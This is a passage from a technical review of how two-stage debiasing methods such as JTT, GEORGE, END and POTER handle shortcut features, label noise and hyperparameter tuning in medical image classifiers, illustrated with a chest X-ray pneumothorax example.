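No single factor cancels both shortcuts. Raising the factor to 31 would cancel the drain, but among patients without a drain it would make the portable scanner evidence against a pneumothorax. In these patients, the odds ratio between scanner and disease is 262 in the original data, 1.3 at a factor of 14 and 0.27 at a factor of 31. At 31, an undrained patient with visible air on a portable image would score only 30%, and hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients.

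Inspecting the error set would not reveal the problem either, because the problem is that some images are missing from it. Every image in the set conflicts with at least one of the two shortcuts.

### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars benchmark to study models that face two shortcuts. The model has to tell city cars from country cars. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

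If the first model follows only the background, its error set contains all the cars on the wrong background. With these proportions, the object still matches the car in 95% of those images. Upweighting them can therefore remove the background's predictive value while leaving the object as predictive as before, which makes the final model more likely to rely on the object.

Li and colleagues tested JTT, LfF and EIIL, along with methods that use shortcut labels and methods that alter the training images. Many reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on another. Worst-group accuracy does not measure this trade-off well, because it mostly reflects the rare images in which both shortcuts, the background and the object, point to the wrong label. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far accuracy dropped when only one of the two did.

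They also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, many pictures of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's accuracy by 26.7 points and that of the models in their comparison by 10.7 points on average. Hospital archives receive far less scrutiny than ImageNet, so an artefact could easily go unnoticed there too.

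Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the trade-off between shortcuts with a linear model. A feature that points to the right label in a share $\rho$ of the training data has a strength of $s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. For patients with a visible sign of disease, the model adds up the strengths of the features that point the right way and subtracts the others:

$$M=s_{\text{sign}}+\sum_{\text{right}}s_j-\sum_{\text{wrong}}s_j$$

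The sums run over the shortcuts that the model still uses, and the model is right only when $M$ is positive. Suppose that diseased and healthy patients are equally common, that the sign of disease is right 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.2, and that the drain and the scanner are each right 95% of the time, which gives them a strength of 2.9 each.

| Which shortcuts are right | $M$ with both in use | $M$ without the scanner | $M$ without either |
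|---|---|---|---|
| both | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| scanner only | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| drain only | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| neither | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

In a portable image of an undrained pneumothorax, the scanner type pushes the model toward the diagnosis and the missing drain pushes it away. While the model uses both shortcuts, they cancel out and its diagnosis depends on how the lung looks. Once developers remove the scanner's influence, the missing drain outweighs the lung's appearance and the model misses the pneumothorax. In this theory, accuracy in the worst group never falls, but the model can get every case wrong in a group it used to get right.

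Alavi's simulations confirmed the predicted direction of change in 99.4% of cases when the assumptions held. When developers had edited the shortcut in only half of the training images, just 35% of the predicted deteriorations occurred. The theory covers edits that make a shortcut uninformative, such as replacing the background. Upweighting an imperfect error set is a much cruder correction, so the theory shows how JTT could worsen results for a group but not how often this happens. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, reports that their interactions are still unknown and suggests that a weak shortcut may even reduce a model's reliance on a strong one.

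Removing a known shortcut therefore does not show that the model now relies on signs of the disease. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that standard tests check only whether a model avoids particular shortcuts, and that the model may have switched to others.

### Hard cases fill the error set

A network can also misclassify an image because the disease is hard to see, as with small or atypical lesions that may look almost the same as healthy tissue. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, distinguish this "inherent hardness" from imbalance, in which a model does badly on a subgroup because the subgroup is too rare to affect the average loss much. They define inherent hardness as the lowest worst-subgroup error that any model could achieve. Weighting can correct an imbalance, but it cannot bring the error below that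 limit.

The ISIC skin lesion data probably contain such a subgroup. Among the images without a coloured patch, 49% show lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy. A standard model had an AUROC of 0.957 overall but 0.875 on this harder subgroup. Group DRO also reached 0.875 on it, even with the true subgroup labels. A first model's mistakes would include many of these lesions, but Group DRO's result gives little reason to expect that giving them extra weight would help.

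Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, evaluated a commercial model that checks the placement of lines and tubes on chest radiographs. It detected them with an AUROC above 0.99 but was less accurate at judging their position, and it did worst on PICC lines, thin catheters that enter through a vein in the arm. The researchers suspect that these lines are harder to see than thicker ones and that their tips lie in rarer and more variable places. If so, hardness and imbalance both contribute, and the errors alone do not show how much it would help to give these cases more weight in training.

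The same study shows how easily an error list can suggest a shortcut that may not exist. All ten badly placed breathing tubes that the model missed were in patients who also had a tube or an endoscope in the oesophagus. The second device could have confused the model, but patients on a ventilator often need a feeding tube as well, so ten out of ten may not be much more than expected by chance.

Upweighting hard cases wastes weight and also helps preserve the shortcut, as the running example shows. A first model that uses both the drain and the lung misclassifies 298 images, including 80 drained pneumothoraces in which it detects no air. The drain is the network's only evidence of disease in those 80 images, so repeating them teaches it to use the drain. When the misclassified images are upweighted by a factor of 14, the odds ratio between drain and disease is still 14, more than double the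 6.1 it would be if the 80 hard cases kept their normal weight.

### The shortcut is stronger in one subgroup than in another

In the chest X-ray case described earlier, a model was more accurate for one sex because men and women had drains and heart monitor wires in different proportions. Alloula and colleagues built a controlled version of this problem from 3,225 CheXpert images. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the shortcut was a pacemaker. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker predicted the correct diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. The test data contained every combination of effusion, pacemaker and sex equally often, so pacemakers gave no information about effusion.

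Even a perfect error set would be misleading here. Conflicting cases make up 5% of one sex and 20% of the other, so four fifths of the error set would come from the second. The square-root rule gives a factor of 19 to cancel the shortcut in the first sex, 4 in the second, and 7 in the pooled data. At a factor of 7, the odds ratio between pacemaker and effusion is 1 overall, but 7.4 for the first sex and 0.33 for the second. A pacemaker would still count as evidence for an effusion in the first sex and against it in the second.

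This model's accuracy fell from 89.8% on validation images, which had the same bias as the training data, to 65.9% on the unbiased test images. The pacemaker caused most of that drop, but a developer who examined the validation results would probably blame sex. In those results, accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by only 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker.

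Alloula and colleagues then gave group DRO and resampling different definitions of the groups. They repeated the experiment with handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and online comments, replacing pacemaker and sex with other attributes. The table shows averages over the four datasets and both methods. Its last column shows how far the weighted training data remain from the unbiased test data.

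| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy in the worse subgroup | Gap between subgroups (points) | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 | 0.527 |
| sex | 69.4% | 7.2 | 0.527 |
| random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 | 0.527 |
| aligned and conflicting cases | 77.2% | 4.0 | 0.113 |
| pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 | 0.113 |
| pacemaker, diagnosis and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 | 0 |

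The subgroups in the accuracy columns are the two sexes, or their equivalent in the other datasets. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis helped the sex with the lower accuracy, but balancing by sex did not. Grouping by sex lowered performance on the unbiased test data in 10 of 16 experiments, which also included two other methods. But the differences in the table between standard training and balancing by sex are small and well within the variation between training runs.

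The researchers explain the pattern with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D=\sum_{c=1}^{8}u_c\ln\frac{u_c}{w_c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex. Each combination has share $u_c = 1/8$ in the test data and share $w_c$ in the weighted training data. (Their paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but its values match the order used here.) Each sex already makes up half of the training data, so balancing by sex changes none of the shares and the divergence stays at 0.527. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis reduces it to 0.113. The remainder is the difference between the sexes calculated above, and it disappears only when the grouping also includes sex.

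The divergence correlated strongly with performance on the unbiased test data, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97. But most of the groupings have a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlation mainly confirms that groups have to take the shortcut into account. The theory also predicts that balancing by sex should make no difference, so it doesn't explain why doing so often did harm. Random groups did about as badly, which suggests that the methods themselves reduce performance unless the groups are useful enough to compensate. A hospital that has not recorded the shortcut also cannot calculate the divergence, because it doesn't know the shortcut's shares.

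A perfect error set for a two-stage method would divide the data into aligned and conflicting cases, and this grouping worked nearly as well as the full group labels. The researchers also found that reweighting tolerates a good deal of noise in the groups. With half of the pacemaker-and-diagnosis annotations reassigned at random, accuracy in the worse subgroup was still 74.1%. But the mistakes in a real error set are not random. In the portable-scanner example, the missing cases all belong to one kind of patient. JTT's results in the same study also depended heavily on which subgroups the researchers used to tune it.

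### A conflicting group with no members

In the skin lesion data, 48% of benign images contain a coloured patch. Suppose that no malignant image in an archive has one. A first model that treats a patch as proof of a benign lesion then makes no mistakes on images with patches, so the error set contains none of them. No upweight factor can add malignant images with patches to the training data, so the final model would put a patient with a melanoma and a patch at risk, just as the first model would.

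Group labels would not help either, because the archive has no malignant lesions with a patch to give more weight to. The labels would only let the developer give more weight to benign lesions without a patch. When Sohoni and colleagues trained a model with the true subgroup labels, its AUROC on images without a patch was 0.923, compared with 0.922 for standard training. A test set from the same archive would also fail to reveal the danger. Worst-group accuracy would cover only the groups in the test set, so a model that calls every patched lesion benign could score perfectly on all the patched images.

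A group can also be empty by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of shortcuts grows. If each shortcut is wrong in 5% of images, independently of the others, an archive of 10,000 images should contain 25 in which two shortcuts are both wrong. It should contain about one in which three shortcuts are all wrong, and there will probably be none in which four are.

The developer has to create or collect the missing cases. Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions would break the link, and Alavi's approach relies on such edits. But a person or program first has to suspect the patch, and the edit must not cover or alter the lesion. Alavi's method can propose edits by comparing images that are difficult for the model with images it classifies confidently. It beat methods with group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when it could choose from a library that already held the right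 edits. When it generated all the edits itself, it improved on standard training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits. The comparison may also fail for a patch that occurs only on benign lesions, since images with the patch are all easy for the model to classify.

### Clustering the images instead of collecting errors

Even when the first model classifies a case correctly, it can represent that case differently from others with the same label. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, uses these differences. Developers train a standard model, take the values in its second-to-last layer for every image, and compress them into fewer dimensions. They then cluster the images within each label, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated the clusters are, and split these further to find small ones that the first pass missed. Finally, they train a new model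 with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

In the portable-scanner example, GEORGE could place the 150 pneumothoraces from portable scanners in their own cluster, even though the first model diagnoses them correctly. Sohoni and colleagues also give a general reason to expect useful clusters. If a model does worse on one subgroup than on another with the same label, it must represent the two differently, because identical representations would lead to equal performance.

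In practice, the clusters were often far from pure. On Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained about 91% of that group's images, but only about 19% of the cluster belonged to the group. JTT's error set had almost the same precision. Clustering did better on landbirds on water, capturing about 93% of them, while JTT's error set missed nearly two thirds. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%.

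On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, whereas group DRO with the true labels reached 89.3%. The gap was largely due to the features used for clustering. When the researchers instead clustered the output of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, blond men made up about 93% of the images in the best cluster, compared with about 14% before, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, however, BiT's features worked worse than the standard model's, so a developer without group labels would not know which to use.

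The skin lesion results show a different limit, because Sohoni and colleagues found the subgroups accurately but the final model did not improve. Their merged clusters separated images without a patch from the others with a precision above 99% and a recall above 97%. The final model's AUROC was 0.912 on images without a patch, slightly below the 0.922 of standard training, and 0.876 on lesions that needed a biopsy. Reweighting could not supply the missing evidence for the group that was hard to diagnose.

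In 70% of runs, one cluster consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy, although the model had no information about biopsies. Someone inspecting the clusters could have found both the patches and the harder lesions. GEORGE itself treats the two alike, because a cluster doesn't show whether it reflects an artefact or a form of the disease.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, show why dividing answers into right and wrong is too coarse when there are several weak subgroups. Their network recognised aquatic mammals with 54.6% accuracy, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales. An error set would mix beavers and whales, although the network may fail on them for different reasons. The researchers instead search the image features for several separate directions that vary with the model's loss, scores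 and correctness. These directions matched the true subgroups much better than a single direction based on correctness did. But their tests used everyday photographs, and the method still depends on the trained model's behaviour to find the subgroups.

### Why images and labels cannot identify the shortcut

Collecting more images would not solve the problem that Puli and colleagues exposed with their proof, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a small example. Translated into medical terms, the example has two hospitals of equal size and two visible features, each of which either points to the right diagnosis or does not.

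| | Feature 1 is right | Feature 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, first hospital | 75% | 80% |
| Version A, second hospital | 75% | 90% |
| Version B, first hospital | 80% | 85% |
| Version B, second hospital | 70% | 85% |

In version A, feature 1 is the sign of disease, because it is equally reliable at every hospital, and feature 2 is the shortcut. In version B it is the other way round. If the archive does not record the hospital, the developer sees only the pooled data, which are identical in both versions. Feature 1 is right in 75% of cases and feature 2 in 85%. Both are right in 63.75% of cases, only feature 1 in 11.25%, only feature 2 in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Any algorithm that works only from these data must treat both versions the same way, so it will choose the wrong feature in at least one.

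Lin and colleagues prove that for any such dataset, another process would have produced the same images and labels but with different reliable features. They also tested the example with coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the reliable feature and its colour was the shortcut, and in the other the roles were reversed. The shortcut gave the right label for only 10% of the test data. For comparison, they included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment and requires a label for the environment each image came from.

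| Method | Environments known | Test accuracy, shape reliable | Test accuracy, colour reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL works when colour is the shortcut and fails when colour is the reliable feature. In both cases, its first model relies on colour because colour predicts the label better. EIIL then treats whatever the first model relies on as the shortcut. If a completely collapsed lung is easier to see than the artefact, a two-stage method could likewise train the final model to ignore the collapsed lung.

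The methods can still work when their assumptions about the shortcut hold. In AFR, Qiu and colleagues assume that the set-aside images the first model predicts badly come from the conflicting groups. If that model has learned to recognise the portable scanner, it will predict the 150 portable pneumothoraces well, and AFR will give them little weight.

| Method | Assumption about the shortcut | A medical case that breaks it |
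|---|---|---|
| JTT | An early-stopped network has learned mainly the shortcut | The disease is easier to see than the artefact |
| LfF | The loss falls first on cases where the shortcut is right | The network learns artefact and disease at the same speed |
| EIIL | The first model relies on the shortcut, whose link to the disease varies | The first model relies on a real sign of disease |
| SPARE | Early outputs separate cases by shortcut, and small clusters are the conflicting ones | A rare form of the disease makes up the small cluster |
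| Correct-n-Contrast | Images with the same label but different predictions differ in the shortcut | They differ in the size of the lesion |
| AFR | A trained model's poor predictions on new images mark conflicting cases | A second artefact makes the prediction right |
| GEORGE | Weak subgroups form separate clusters in the network's features | The features barely register the difference |

Lin and colleagues suggest supplying the missing information with an additional variable, such as when or where each image was taken. Their method, ZIN, uses this variable to divide the data into environments. It searches for the division in which a single classifier does worst compared with classifiers fitted separately to each environment, while also searching for features that keep this difference small. Hospitals usually record suitable variables, such as the date of the scan and the department that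 ordered it.

Such a variable helps only if the link between the shortcut and the disease changes with it while the link between the real signs and the disease does not. If the hospital bought its portable scanner halfway through the period, the scan date could help identify the scanner as a shortcut. The date would not help identify the drain as one, because doctors treated pneumothorax with drains throughout, so the drain would look as dependable as the air around the lung by ZIN's criterion.

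## Label errors in the error set

Some of the images that a first model gets wrong have the wrong recorded diagnosis. If the archive lists a healthy patient as having a pneumothorax, a reasonably good model will predict "no pneumothorax", and JTT will count that prediction as a mistake and add the image to the error set. The final model then trains on the wrong diagnosis many times over. A first model that memorises wrong labels therefore puts fewer mislabelled images in the error set than one that doesn't.

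### How a 2% error rate fills the error set

Suppose a random 2% of the diagnosis labels in every group of the running example are wrong, and the first model bases its predictions on the drain.

| Recorded in the error set as | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 196 | 176 | 47% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 176 | 16 | 8% |
| Whole error set | 372 | 192 | 34% |

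The 176 wrong labels in the top row belong to healthy patients without a drain, 2% of 8,820. They make up nearly half of the row because they come from a group 44 times as large as the one they appear to belong to. With an error rate of $\eta$, the share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{\eta\, n_{\text{large}}}{\eta\, n_{\text{large}}+(1-\eta)\,n_{\text{small}}}=\frac{0.02\times 8820}{0.02\times 8820+0.98\times 200}\approx 47\%.$$

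The error set contains 192 of the archive's 200 wrong labels. The next table shows how the best possible scores change at an upweight factor of 14, using the detection rates assumed earlier for air around the lung.

| Wrong labels in the archive | Wrong among "pneumothorax, no drain" | Score, no drain and no air | Score, drain and air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% | 74% |
| 2% | 47% | 24% | 61% |
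| 5% | 70% | 44% | 48% |
| 10% | 83% | 61% | 34% |

With 2% of labels wrong, a cut-off of 50% still works, although healthy patients without a drain score far too high. At 5%, the best predictor misses every pneumothorax in patients with a drain. At 10%, it reverses the drain rule and calls patients diseased only if they have no drain. Among patients whom the first model diagnoses correctly, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones once $\lambda\eta>1-\eta$, or $\eta>1/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 6.7% for $\lambda=14$ and about 1% for $\lambda=100$, the value Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

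*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) reports something close to this reversal. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 56.5%, 6.0% and 2.7%. Its average accuracy at 30% was 10.7%, so the model had learned almost the opposite of the task. Standard training's worst-group accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 62.9%. LfF was robust on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it fell from 78.8% to 8.0% with 10% of the labels wrong. JTT's result at 10% is better than the threshold suggests, perhaps because its first model had already memorised some of the wrong labels.

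### How noisy diagnostic labels are

An error rate of 2% is probably optimistic for chest radiographs. The large public collections get most of their labels from software that reads radiology reports. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes the rules for CheXpert. The software searches the report's summary for each finding and marks it as positive, negative or uncertain. Mentions it cannot classify count as positive, and unmentioned findings stay blank. If developers treat blanks as negative, a patient with a persisting pneumothorax whose report says only "no change" can be labeled healthy.

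Estimates of label accuracy depend on what researchers compare the labels with. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked the software's output on 1,000 reports. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.00 for pneumothorax but 0.76 for pneumonia. These scores measure only how accurately the software labeled the reports, which may themselves be wrong. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* cites an estimated accuracy above 90% for both NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert.

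Checks against the images give a much wider range. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a radiologist reviewed 200 images from each collection twice, and judged 67.5% and 65% of the NIH labels and 81% and 77% of the CheXpert labels correct in the two reviews. Three physicians who were not radiologists judged between 61% and 84% correct. But in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, labels extracted from radiology reports agreed with the majority of three radiologists on 97% of 1,344 NIH images. The comparison only distinguished normal from abnormal images, and the selection of images may also explain part of the gap. Neither study gives a separate error rate for pneumothorax.

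### Wrong labels and disagreements

Some of these apparent errors are disagreements between experts. In the study of 1,344 images, individual readers agreed with each other on 94.8% of them, less often than the extracted labels agreed with the majority. Even the single radiologist who read the NIH images twice reached the same verdict on only 92%. The reported figure for CheXpert is 56%, but this cannot be right if both readings covered the same 200 images. With 162 labels confirmed in one reading and 154 in the other, the two must agree on at least 116 images, or 58%.

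A label is plainly wrong if any competent reader would reject it, for example because the software missed the word "no" before "pneumothorax". A case is disputed if competent readers disagree, as when one radiologist takes a faint line for the edge of a collapsed lung and another takes it for a fold of skin. Developers can correct a plain mistake, but they have no agreed label to replace a disputed one. Disputed images are also likely to include the hard, subtle disease that a hospital most wants to detect. Several independent readings help to distinguish plain mistakes from disputed cases, because readers should all reject a plain mistake but split over a disputed case. Labels settled by consensus hide this difference. For example, *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* describes a set of 1,000 CheXpert reports for which two radiologists resolved their disagreements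 by consensus.

### Why a noise-robust first model does not help

Oh and colleagues point out that a case can have a high loss either because it conflicts with the shortcut or because its label is wrong. Two-stage methods treat a high loss as a sign of conflict with the shortcut, whereas methods for noisy labels usually treat a low loss as a sign that the label is correct. Generalised cross-entropy, which LfF uses to keep its first model biased, is also a common loss for training on noisy labels.

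Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* why a robust loss in the first stage is not enough. It helps the model learn the true pattern despite label errors, but the model's predictions then disagree with the wrong labels, so the mislabeled examples enter the error set. Most of these examples come from the large aligned groups, and they eventually outnumber the conflicting cases.

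RAD is a two-stage method that leaves all but the last layer of a trained network unchanged. It first trains a deliberately restricted last layer, then trains a new one with the errors upweighted. On CelebA, with 20% of the labels flipped, RAD's worst-group accuracy was 0% with the ordinary loss and 46.5% with a robust one, compared with 83.9% on clean labels. On coloured digits, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one, at 47.2% against 89.5%. SELF, a related method that retrains only on the misclassified images with the highest loss, fell from 92.8% to 7.6% on Waterbirds with 10% of the labels flipped.

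Robust training can also leave small groups vulnerable to label errors, even without upweighting. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested three noise-aware methods on altered everyday photographs. Calibration, the match between scores and actual frequencies, held up in the majority group until about 25% of the labels were wrong, but in the minority group it was sensitive to much lower error rates.

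### Correcting labels from similar images

Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels before the first stage. Each image takes the majority label among the $k$ images closest to it in the network's features:

$$\hat y_i=1\quad\text{if}\quad\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}y_j\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours, and $y_j$ is 1 for one label and 0 for the other. If the neighbours share the image's true label and 20% of labels are wrong at random, about 80% of the votes are right. On Waterbirds at 30% noise, RAD lost only four points with this correction but fell to 19.5% without it.

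Conditions were favourable because the network had learned its features from clean labels and the researchers had also chosen their settings on clean labels. They retrained on the Waterbirds validation images, where landbirds are as common on water as on land, so conflicting images had many neighbours of their own kind. CelebA is a harder test because blond men make up only 0.9% of its validation images. Its worst-group accuracy was still 79.5% at 30% noise, so the correction can preserve a rare group if the features separate the labels well.

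In the running example, only 180 of the 1,062 patients with visible air and no drain have a pneumothorax, so a vote among similar images would relabel all 180 as healthy. It would also relabel the 20 patients who have a pneumothorax but neither a drain nor visible air. The vote approximates the best predictor on the unweighted data, which misses all 200, so the correction would remove the cases that the second stage needs.

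### Removing outliers before upweighting

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, keep the labels but remove unusual cases from JTT's error set. They measure how far each case lies from the average of its class in the network's second-to-last layer, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)}$$

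Here $x$ is the case's list of feature values, and $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the mean and covariance of the class. Outliers stay in the training data with a weight of 1. If the filter is wrong, this does less damage than deleting them.

Worst-group accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 77.3% on MultiNLI. On FEVER, a text dataset for checking factual claims, it stayed at about 50%, although average accuracy rose slightly. The researchers inspected 100 outliers from each dataset and found 24 annotation errors in FEVER and 10 in MultiNLI, compared with 1 and 4, respectively, among 100 ordinary cases. The filter finds errors, but at least three quarters of the sampled outliers were correctly labelled.

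A filter of this kind could remove undrained pneumothoraces. Since 80% of pneumothoraces have a drain, an undrained one lies 2 standard deviations from the class average for drain presence, compared with 0.5 for a drained one.

### Selecting uncertain cases

Oh and colleagues replace the error set with the cases on which the first model is least certain. Their method, END, measures uncertainty by entropy:

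$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy depends only on the score $p$, so a wrong label alone does not get a case selected. But the first model must not memorise the wrong labels, so END trains it with a robust loss, penalises overconfidence and averages predictions over many versions of its parameters. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the selected images were conflicting, compared with 5% of the training data.

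The method needs a first model that has learned something about the disease as well as the shortcut. A model that uses only the drain gives every undrained patient the same score, whether healthy or ill. If the model also uses the lung, the least certain cases in the running example are the 1,062 patients with air but no drain and the 242 with a drain but no air. This selection includes 342 of the 380 conflicting cases, but those 342 make up only 26% of it. The selection might also include many images on which radiologists disagree.

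END also helped on measurements of drug-protein binding strength, which contain natural errors. In one of the two datasets, upweighting the highest-loss cases raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79.

### Comparing the archive with a checked reference set

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid the first model's errors altogether. Their method, POTER, starts from a reference set of images with checked diagnoses and group labels. Within each recorded diagnosis, it calculates the cheapest way to shift the weight of the training images onto the reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between their features. The solution gives each training image a value $f_i$, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image counted for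 more. Its weight is then proportional to

$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ determines how unequal the weights are. After some rescaling and a cap on the largest weights, the developers train a single model.

Suppose the reference set contains undrained pneumothoraces. A healthy undrained patient recorded as diseased should look different from them and get a low weight, but only if the features capture the collapsed lung. If they mainly capture whether a drain is present, the mislabelled patient will resemble the reference set and get a high weight. The general-purpose encoder that Jo and colleagues used separates birds well, but it may be worse at detecting the faint line near the ribs that can indicate a collapsed lung.

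The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with randomly flipped labels. Jo and colleagues also tested RAD with neighbour correction when the errors affected the whole training process.

| Method | Reported by | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Neighbour correction, clean features | Stromberg and colleagues | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
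| Neighbour correction, errors throughout | Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Much of neighbour correction's robustness came from the clean features. It did even worse when errors occurred only in the conflicting groups, as they would if radiologists overlooked undrained pneumothoraces. As the error rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER's fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. But the researchers built the reference set from conflicting groups alone for this test and from a balanced mix for random errors. A hospital would not know whether its label errors were random or confined to the conflicting groups.

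POTER tolerated a small or flawed reference set when the training labels had no added errors. Worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with about 60 reference images instead of 599, and 82.5% with 30% of the reference labels flipped. A version without group labels reached 89.3%, but the Waterbirds validation images are already balanced by background within each type of bird, whereas an ordinary hospital sample would contain the same link between drain and disease as the archive. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) likewise reports weights close to zero for almost all mislabelled minority cases, and its method also relies on a carefully labelled set with group labels.

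### When rare disease looks like a label error

The simplest filter drops the cases with the highest loss. If the first model uses only the drain, all 372 images recorded as "pneumothorax, no drain" have the same loss, and no cut-off can separate the 196 correct labels from the 176 wrong ones. If it also uses the lung, a cut-off can remove 159 of the wrong labels, but it also removes the 20 genuine pneumothoraces in which the model detects no air. A filter can therefore find many label errors and still discard the most subtle disease.

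*Robust Learning at Noisy Labeled Medical Images* (2019), a study of skin lesions, warns that training on low-uncertainty cases probably ignores the minority class and hard examples. It instead weights each case by how likely its label is to be correct, treating a label as less reliable if the case lies in a sparser region of the feature space than its neighbours. This rule could also reduce the weight given to a rare lesion with few similar images.

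Measuring the trade-off would require medical images with known groups and several independent readings of each image. Researchers could then count how many wrong labels, disputed cases and genuine rare cases a filter removes from each group. The experiments with JTT, RAD, END and POTER cannot provide these counts, because they used bird images, portraits, digits, text and drug measurements, and most of the label errors were artificial.

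A hospital could also have radiologists re-read the error set, which doesn't require anyone to suspect the drain beforehand. In the running example, the error set has 565 images and contains 192 of the 200 wrong labels. Readers in the study of 1,344 NIH images took 2.3 hours on average to label them all, but looking for a small pneumothorax would take longer than deciding whether an image is normal. If two people read each image, a correct label is less likely to be changed because one of them overlooked a subtle pneumothorax. Images they disagree on could stay in the training data at their normal weight.

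## Choosing settings and checking the result without group labels

A hospital that uses JTT must choose the upweight factor, how strongly to penalise large parameters, and when to stop training the identification and final models. Developers normally choose such settings by training many candidate models and keeping the one that does best on validation images. Liu and colleagues ranked their candidates by worst-group accuracy, so the validation images' group labels determined which model they kept, although they trained no model on those labels.

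Other methods described as label-free depend on group labels in the same way. Garg and colleagues list EIIL, DFR and Correct-n-Contrast with JTT as methods that need these labels for validation. SPARE's developers also used them. GEORGE is one of the few exceptions.

### Tuning on average accuracy

Without group labels, the obvious replacement is average accuracy. The table compares four models from the running example. Its middle column gives worst-class accuracy, which is the lower of the accuracy among diseased patients and the accuracy among healthy ones. Calculating it requires only the diagnosis.

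| What the model uses | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| drain only | 96.2% | 80.0% | 0% |
| drain and lung, cut-off 50% | 97.0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| drain and lung, cut-off 10% | 89.2% | 88.2% | 0% |
| lung only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |

A developer choosing by average accuracy would pick the second model, which misses every undrained pneumothorax, because it scores seven points higher than the model that uses only the lung.

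Liu and colleagues measured how choosing settings without group labels affects worst-group accuracy on two benchmarks. They tuned three methods once on average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, and once on worst-group validation accuracy. They then compared worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
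|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

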